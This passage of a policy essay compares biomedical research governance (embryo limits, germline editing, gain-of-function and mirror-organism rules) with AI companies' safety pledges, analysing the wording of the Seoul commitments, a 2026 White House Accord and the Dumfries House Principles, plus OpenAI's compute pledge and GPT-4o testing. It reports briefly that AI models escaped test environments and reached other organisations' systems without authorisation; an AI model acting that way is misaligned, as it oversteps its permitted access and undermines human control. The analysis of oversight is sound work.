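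Funding conditions can also fail when the government withdraws. The regulations barred federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) unless a national Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. In 1980 the government let the board lapse and gave its budget to another commission. No IVF project could then get approval, so the review requirement became a ban on federal funding. Private clinics continued on patients' fees and other private money. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had lost its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

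### The 14-day limit

Britain relied on licences and criminal law, which covered private laboratories as well. After the first IVF baby was born in 1978, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its 1984 report proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, appears at about that time, and an embryo can seldom split into twins afterwards. The committee knew people disagreed about an embryo's moral status, but thought the law needed a precise limit to reassure the public.

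In 1985 two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority. Parliament replaced it with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which created a statutory regulator and forbade it to license work on embryos beyond the 14-day limit. A scientist who keeps an embryo for longer can go to prison for up to ten years.

For a quarter of a century, researchers could obey the 14-day limit without giving anything up, because embryos did not survive that long in culture. That changed in 2016, when teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped the experiments because of the limit. The Rockefeller case is more informative because professional guidelines required its scientists to stop, though no American statute did.

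Those guidelines changed once the limit began to prevent experiments that scientists could otherwise do. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed culturing embryos past the limit from its list of prohibited work. It set no new limit, but said that a specialised review might permit such research where the law allowed it and the public broadly supported it. Supporters could reasonably say that scientists now had more to learn from the third week, when many pregnancies fail. But nobody had made that case while the experiments were impossible, so the timing also fits a profession loosening a rule that had started to restrict its work.

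British law did not change when the guidelines did. In late 2024 the UK regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, backed extending the limit to 28 days, but only Parliament can amend the Act. The Act's definition of an embryo also largely excludes structures grown from stem cells to imitate embryos. Researchers and ethicists published a voluntary code for these structures in 2024.

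### He Jiankui and edited babies

In December 2015, scientists met in Washington for the first international summit on human gene editing. They discussed germline editing of human embryos, which makes changes that later generations inherit. The organisers had no statutory authority, but they declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. They did not say who would decide that a consensus existed.

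In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced from Shenzhen that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The father had HIV, but washing his sperm could already prevent infection safely, so the girls bore the risks of editing for little benefit. At about the same time, He and colleagues published five ethical principles for such work in *The CRISPR Journal*, including one about helping families in need. The journal later retracted the article, partly because He had not disclosed his experiment.

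Scientists around the world condemned him within days, but the children had already been born. Several American scientists had known something of his plans when peer pressure might still have stopped him, and none raised a public alarm. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what he did but carried no clear criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, after finding that they had forged ethics documents. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime in 2021.

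Cook-Deegan gives a reason to doubt that every country should have made germline editing a crime much earlier. In 1995 researchers proposed moving the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg, so that her child would not inherit a disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The change would pass to later generations, so a broad ban on germline changes would forbid it, although it was hardly what the people who wrote such bans had feared. Britain prohibited the treatment at first, but Parliament legalised a form of it in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. A criminal ban leaves officials less discretion, which makes it harder for scientists to escape but also limits how officials can respond to new evidence.

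### Dangerous pathogens and mirror bacteria

The United States is now trying a stricter version of the funding model for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. The dispute over these experiments dates from 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka produced forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The government paused funding for some such work from 2014 to 2017, then reviewed projects case by case. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend potentially dangerous projects and write a new policy.

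*Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued in July, bars federal funding for work likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the work could cause serious harm to society. An independent board must review borderline projects before an agency can fund them. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A scientist or university that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

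A footnote to the prohibition says that the possible contribution to vaccines and other medical products "should be weighed" against the potential harm. So although the prohibition looks like a filter in Nozick's sense, a scientist may be unable to tell whether it applies until somebody has done the weighing. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said that the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall called it an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

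Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in mid-November 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, but another gives them 180 days, which would end in January 2027.

Privately funded research remains the main gap, fifty years after the first Guidelines. The government concedes in another footnote that it needs new legislation to stop dangerous research that it does not fund. Universities that take federal life-science money must report such work, but institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the old Guidelines with rules for biological hazards in general. These would again be a condition of funding, and NIH invites suggestions for encouraging others to comply voluntarily.

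The same policy prohibits funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each component. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should make one unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to support attempts. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave up the work.

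Like the 1974 letter, this call came from people able to do the work, who asked everyone to refrain because of a danger that nobody had demonstrated. The call became a funding rule in under two years. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who favours tighter controls, welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. But no government has passed a law against mirror organisms, and scientists disagree about whether to ban the research now.

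Most researchers currently lose little by complying, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. The *Science* article estimated that doing so was at least a decade away. The 14-day limit was just as easy to keep before 2016. Conflict is likely to come sooner over mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins, would let chemists produce such drugs more cheaply, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The American policy names mirror organisms but not mirror ribosomes.

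## What AI pledges say and what their wording can bind

AI companies pay for most of their own research, so no funding agency can do for AI what NIH did for recombinant DNA. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' promises. How far a promise can bind a company depends first on its wording.

### The early principles

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviews 84 documents in which companies, governments, professional bodies and others set out principles for AI. Nearly nine in ten dated from after 2016. The paper sorts their contents into eleven broad principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and human dignity in 13.

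Much of this agreement was in the wording. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Two companies could sign the same list even if one took transparency to mean publishing its source code and the other took it to mean telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

Counting the principles in a document can also mislead. The consultant Roger Clarke scored 22 early documents, starting with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, by how many of 50 principles each reflected at least modestly. On such a scale, a text that mentions 40 values in passing would score higher than one that makes a single firm promise.

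Many lists of AI principles resemble the principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that they might change little, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to the patient. They belong to an old profession with settled norms. Hospitals use tested methods, such as ethics committees, to turn principles into practice. A doctor who behaves badly can be sued or lose the licence to practise. AI developers need no licence, and they work for companies whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect.

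American boards that reviewed research on human subjects existed before the Belmont principles, which supports his argument. But the boards needed standards to apply, so his argument does not show that principles are useless.

### The parts of a pledge

A company could turn "AI should be safe" into a promise specific enough that people could tell if the company broke it. For example, it could pledge that if tests show a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until a named laboratory confirms that the safeguards work. The pledge would also require the company to publish the laboratory's findings within 30 days of the test, and to pay a fixed sum to a public fund if it released the model early. Only a published vote of the board could waive the rule.

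That promise has eight parts, and weak wording can spoil any of them. "AI should be safe," for example, does not identify who has to act. If a company says it "will aim to" do something rather than that it "will" do it, it breaks its word only by not trying, which is much harder to prove than not doing it. The trigger is the event that brings the duty into force, here a test result. The required act should be something outsiders can observe, such as withholding a release, because people can disagree about whether safeguards are "robust." Without a deadline, the company can always say it will keep the promise later.

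The last three parts concern what happens after the promise is made. Somebody has to check whether the company keeps its promise, and it matters whether the checker reports to the public, to a regulator or only to the company paying for the check. The pledge may also include a penalty for breaking the promise and an escape clause, which lets the company set the promise aside in stated circumstances. Some escape clauses are explicit, like the board vote in the example, while others are only a couple of words, such as "as appropriate".

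One broad escape clause can cancel all the other parts of a pledge, so these parts can't simply be scored and added up. They also show only whether outsiders could recognise a breach. A promise to publish a report by Friday has a clear actor, verb, act and deadline, but it is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense because keeping it requires giving up almost nothing.

### If this capability, then this safeguard

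By 2024 frontier developers, the companies training the most capable general-purpose models, had begun to make more precise promises. In May of that year 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework is a policy that sets out which safeguards a model's dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic, another signatory, had published such a policy in 2023.

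In a typical framework, the company first describes a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with little training real help in making a known biological weapon. It then sets a threshold and tests new models against it, ideally with a margin for abilities that the tests miss. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. These may include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model, and security against theft of its weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run a copy). Some frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards are not ready.

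The method resembles the one scientists chose at Asilomar, where they matched containment to estimated risk. It has an advantage over a list of values because the company decides what it will do before it has a finished model and impatient customers. Managers who later want to release the model anyway must break a written rule or change it, and outsiders may notice either one.

But the company usually sets the threshold, designs the test and interprets the result. It can also interpret words such as "significant help" in its own favor. Until a model reaches the threshold, an if-then promise is as easy to keep as the 14-day limit was before 2016.

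In the Seoul text, companies make an unusually strong commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. Yet each company defines its own thresholds, with outside advice where it thinks this appropriate. It must explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. It may withhold commercially sensitive details, and it may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The text sets no penalty, but if a company released a model above its own threshold and published the test results, others could recognise that it had broken its word.

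### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). Over the summer, AI models had escaped their test environments in a series of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

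The Accord is one page long, plus signatures, and lists four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The first layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. These controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second is an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

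The Accord's wording matters more than its length. Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, first published by the Council on Foreign Relations and republished by Homeland Security News Wire, he points out that the signatories introduce the four layers with "we believe each company should implement". He says a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can show that a statement worded this way is false. The Accord's sentence could be true even if none of the six companies ever hired an auditor, since all six might still believe that they should.

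Martin finds the word "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", so he reads this as the firmest promise in the document.

He is slightly too harsh, because the Accord also says "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and the companies say that this holds whether or not the law requires it. An ordinary reader would take that as a promise, though a company's lawyer could reply that "committed" only describes an attitude. Critics could fairly cite the sentence against a company that did nothing, but it would be much weaker evidence against a company that did a little, because the promised acts are so loosely defined. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI governance, complained that the signatories left both "alignment" and "robust internal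 controls" undefined.

"Unintended" has a similar problem. The company decides what it intended, so the Accord doesn't limit any access that the company meant its model to have. Taken literally, the clause is also very demanding, because a single escape would show that the company had failed to "ensure" what it pledged. Three of the six signatories have already reported such incidents, so people are unlikely to read the clause literally.

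The Accord has no trigger like a capability threshold. Its controls apply throughout training and deployment, and a bad audit report does not oblige a company to delay a release. The original text also has no deadline or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several AI companies under existing law.

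Supporters saw the Accord as a foundation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded, telling reporters it was "a start". The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but "may" does not bind them or the government to do so.

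### The December deadlines

On 3 December, officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies and announced dates. The White House's wording, as reported by the broadcaster CNA (2026), is firmer for some tasks than for others. The companies "agreed to" form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and "committed to" having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The wording is weakest for the independent board committee, which is supposed to oversee the other three layers. Each company only "will aim to" have this committee meet by 31 January to review the company's compliance.

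Companies are also pledging to deliver less than before. According to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the companies must announce only "a roadmap and timeline" by 31 December for the technical controls meant to stop models from reaching outside systems. Standards for controls are due by 31 January. A company could therefore meet every deadline without having the technical controls in place.

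Some press reports made the arrangement sound firmer. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the news site Semafor for "binding deadlines" and describes the controls themselves, not just the standards for them, as due by 31 January. It adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Without a consequence, "binding" can mean little more than that the date is definite. The White House's phrase "will aim to" does not make even the date definite for the board committees.

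The dates are still an improvement, because in October nobody could have shown that a company was late. On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a target it accepted. The task force that Trump created on 4 October could ask as well. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days run from its creation, the report is due on 1 February, the day after the second deadline.

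### Effective, verifiable, monitorable, enforceable

Martin proposes judging the Accord by the legal standard for CFIUS agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. CFIUS can fine companies that break these agreements, and in 2024 it disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking one.

An agreement is effective if keeping it would reduce the danger. The four layers are a sensible design and closely resemble what American law requires for public companies' accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud, managers assess their financial controls, outside auditors at most large companies test them, and an independent committee of directors oversees the audit. But those auditors follow detailed standards, a public board inspects their work, and an executive who wilfully certifies false accounts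 can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Accord has similar layers but lacks these supports. An AI auditor would have to assess whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a company with modest controls passes if they work as designed. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

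The Accord is only partly verifiable. Outsiders may be able to confirm that a company has an auditor and a committee, but the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the four layers do not require the findings to be published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Two companies could therefore both announce clean audits after tests of very different difficulty.

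Monitoring means watching over time, and here too the companies mostly watch themselves. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger 2026), which compares the Accord with voluntary promises many of the same firms made in 2023, quotes Trump as saying the companies were going to be "policing each other", but the four layers give no company a right to inspect another. Sanger also reports that the companies committed to embedding outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. That would be serious monitoring, but none of the four layers mentions it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had separately promised embedded evaluators in mid-September, after Amodei called for them. An auditor who visited once a year would probably satisfy the Accord's monitoring requirement.

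Enforceability is the weakest point. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Its main sanction is embarrassment, which may influence a company trying to win customers or sell shares. But outsiders would have to learn about the breach, and most of the evidence would stay inside the company.

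### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, the day after the White House meeting, King Charles held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten principles on AI. He had brought industry leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy conferences, then ran confidential discussions about the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft had not signed the Accord, although its chief executive attended the White House meeting. The White House may not have asked him to sign.

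Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports several of the ten principles. One holds that AI is an essential engine of human progress, and another that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". These are opinions, so no conduct could breach them. Others describe how things ought to be, for example that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly, but they do not specify which company must do what. The principle that humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions comes closest to specifying when it applies, but someone would still have to say which decisions those are.

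Most of this vocabulary was already common in the documents that Jobin and colleagues collected. Dignity and the environment, which few of those documents mentioned, have become more prominent, and the idea of prudence at the frontier reflects newer worries about losing control of AI. There is still no deadline, penalty or means of checking compliance, so there is no need for an escape clause.

The drafters' stated aim, IT-Online (2026) reports, is to "frame human values and limits against which we might judge our choices" rather than to prescribe a system of regulation, so it would be unfair to fault them for not writing a contract. Nieuws.nl's *Koning Charles presenteert tien principes voor AI* reports that the King told his guests the principles could never be the last word on such a fast-moving subject. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers would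 have to turn the principles into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

Critics can still quote what the companies said. At the launch, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI's builders had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". If critics later think OpenAI has rushed a release, they will probably remind him of that statement. But he and the company could deny that the release was rushed, and nothing in the ten principles would settle the disagreement.

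The table sets the four texts side by side.

| Part | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 | December deadlines, 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | 16 companies at first | Six companies | The same six | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others |
| Verb | "commit", weakened in places by "as appropriate" | "believe", "should"; later "are committed to" | "agreed to", "committed to", "will aim to" | Mostly "is" and "should" |
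| Trigger | Risk above a threshold that the company sets | None; applies throughout training and deployment | Calendar dates | None |
| Required act | Publish a framework; do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Four layers of controls and audits; regular meetings | Form a team, hire an auditor, announce a plan, set minimum standards, try to hold a board committee meeting | None specified |
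| Deadline | February 2025 for the framework | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Who checks | The company, which explains any outside role | An internal team, an auditor and a board committee | The same, with the task force following progress | Nobody |
| Penalty | None | None | None | None |
| Escape clause | The company may change its approach if it gives public reasons | None stated; undefined terms serve the purpose | "Aim to", for the board committee | None needed |

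The oldest of the four texts, from 2024, is the most demanding. In it, companies accepted that they might have to withhold a model altogether. The Accord's four layers never require this, even though the incidents of 2026 had made the danger more concrete. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, pointed out that the Accord also left out the slower pace of development that Amodei and Altman had urged two weeks earlier.

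The two texts might work better together. The Seoul commitments produced frameworks with thresholds but no outside check, and the Accord provides for auditors without giving them a threshold to apply. A company could instruct its new auditor to test whether the company has followed its own framework and to publish the result. The instruction would take one sentence in the auditor's contract, but neither text requires it.

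## How a principle reaches a decision inside a company

Executives publish a company's principles, but most of the people who have to apply them are engineers, testers and product managers working towards a launch date months or years later. For a principle to affect the launch, someone has to turn it into a test with a pass mark, and someone has to be responsible for that test and have the money and time to run it. Reviewers then need the power to delay the product, and whoever makes the final decision has to respect their review. A principle can stop affecting the decision at any of these steps, often without anyone deciding to abandon it.

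### From published text to launch

Suppose a company has said that its models should not help people make biological weapons. Its staff write a test that a model passes if it refuses 95% of dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who rewords a request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. So a model could pass the test and still help a user who keeps asking. The test is informative, but by relying on it the staff have replaced the published principle with a weaker requirement.

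Some of the promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 narrowed in this way. The companies had agreed to reward outsiders who reported problems with their systems. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met this commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

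Other principles never get a passing score. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One had recommended software that measures how well a model works for different groups of people. Engineers asked him whether they needed a score of 80% or 85%, and such questions often had no clear answer. Companies rely on numerical targets, so they can easily postpone work on a value that has none.

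The person responsible for a test needs authority as well as a job title. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that their coworkers were mostly friendly, but that senior managers would not let ethics staff get in the way of a launch. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

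Product managers usually controlled the money and time. If a data set needed new labels before anyone could test for bias, the ethics staff sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for them from its own budget, even though the work might delay that team's product.

Many product teams also sought review only after they had trained the model, when a major change would threaten the launch date. Interviewees had better experiences when they saw a product at the design stage. Even a timely review can fail if the people launching the product do not wait for it. OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board to evaluate releases. According to NeuronFeed, former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified in court in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it.

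The last step depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. James, an intern at a company that made its money from users' attention, worked on slowing down parts of the platform to reduce harm. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing things down, and he never saw evidence strong enough. Two companies that both publish the principle that safety comes first could make opposite decisions under the same uncertainty, if one launches unless someone proves harm and the other waits until someone shows the product is safe.

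### Theories of decoupling

Sociologists studied decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, long before AI companies existed. In a 1977 article, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them to. For example, a head teacher may introduce a policy to improve teaching but seldom see whether teachers follow it in the classroom. The school gains legitimacy from the policy either way. Close inspection might reveal failures or disrupt lessons that already work, so the head has reasons to keep the goals vague and trust the staff.

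In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organisations facing conflicting demands can satisfy some audiences with talk and others with action. An AI company might reassure regulators and worried employees with a safety statement and please investors with a fast launch. On this view, talk can take the place of action, because people who might have objected to the launch relax once they have read the statement. But critics can quote the statement back at the company, so the outcome probably depends on whether they keep watching after the announcement.

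Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished policies that nobody carries out from policies that people carry out to no effect. A company that promises to test its models and does not is an example of the first. An example of the second is a company that tests every model with questions no model could fail. It follows its policy without reducing any danger, and an auditor who checks only that the tests took place would miss the problem. Bromley and Powell thought the second situation had become more common because outsiders now demand transparency and regard an unused policy as a moral failure. It is most likely where results are hard to measure, and Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for that reason.

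A weakness of these theories is that they can explain almost any gap between principle and practice after the fact. A new safety team may fall short of its purpose because nobody yet knows how to do the work, or because hiring takes time. The gap would be better evidence of decoupling if it persisted while the company found staff and money for other projects, or if managers refused requests they had the resources to grant.

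### Codes and persuasion

A conscientious employee might still act on a principle when the company's procedures fail. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a written code makes this more likely. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, and recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

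Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. For each of 11 situations, drawn mostly from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online, participants then chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

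The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars pass emissions tests they would otherwise have failed. Of the professionals who saw the code, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 (38%) who did not see it.

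The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a standard calculation suggests the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more in a single situation. The comparison group had also heard that the company was ethical, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement. Participants reported what they would do, with no job or deadline at stake. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

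McNamara and colleagues did find that none of the 19 students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal chose to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A vivid example may work better than a list of duties, but students who follow the news may also differ in other ways. The experiment tested a code with no owner, budget or review behind it, so it is weak evidence of what a code could do with that support.

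The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had no formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. One worked out which people on a team had the most influence and made sure they were in the room when he presented his results. Another, called Kate in the paper, avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help teams make a better product. Her approach works when a fairer product is also a better one, but it is much less useful when the two goals conflict.

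Persuasion also depends on relationships, which frequent reorganisations break up. James had three bosses during his three-month internship. Relying on persuasion puts the risk on individuals, too. One interviewee quit because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection.

These interviews are good evidence of how principles get lost, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, while those with the worst stories may have been legally barred from telling them. Most of the examples concern fairness and online harm. A test for biological weapons might get more support from senior managers because a failure could be catastrophic, but it would still compete with a launch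 date.

### A fifth of the computing power

Unlike most ethical principles, OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power included a number. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by company co-founder Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run models.

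OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power covered only capacity it had secured by July 2023. If a company had 100 units then and 1,000 units four years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the later total. The schedule was unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team who said nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

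Sutskever and Leike were responsible for the pledge but did not control the chips. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra capacity in between. About half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. Five of them said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which cost Sutskever his influence, while another said the problem began earlier. The team published some research, but OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

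OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked whether the company would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power was going to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, NDTV reported. He added that the company had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across OpenAI, not just one team. Altman repeated the commitment on social media.

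In the original announcement, OpenAI said many teams would contribute, which partly supports this reply. But it promised the computing power specifically to "superintelligence alignment", and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI counted that existing work towards the 20%, the commitment would be much easier to meet than the one it announced.

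Nobody can yet prove that OpenAI broke the literal pledge, because the four years run until July 2027. Still, the refused requests are strong evidence that the promise had little influence on the company's budget. If the sources are right, managers turned down the team that OpenAI had called its main bet on the problem, even though the team was well below its promised share. But the sources spoke anonymously, and people close to a team that was turned down may not know what other safety teams received.

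### One week for GPT-4o

The Superalignment team worked on future systems, so OpenAI could put off the team's needs without delaying a product. GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT that could handle speech and images as well as text, had a launch date in May 2024. By then OpenAI had turned its principles about dangerous models into a release rule, which its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) summarises. Under the rule, OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI had also joined the commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to red-team new models, which means having its own staff and outsiders try to make them misbehave.

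In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. According to the version in the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish in time for the launch. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before this testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the model.

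OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for several weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in different cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that there would be little time for analysis. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future.

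Part of OpenAI's defence is its fallback plan. In April the preparedness team and senior managers had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was designed to protect the launch date, but it also let the safety team change which model OpenAI launched, provided the testers had enough time to notice a problem. A week may be enough time to run a fixed list of tests but not to investigate a strange result.

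The one-week figure also leaves out other testing. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. GPT-4o launched on 13 May, so the last six weeks of that work could not affect the decision to launch, but they could still affect features that OpenAI had held back. The company said it had delayed some audio and visual features for safety reasons.

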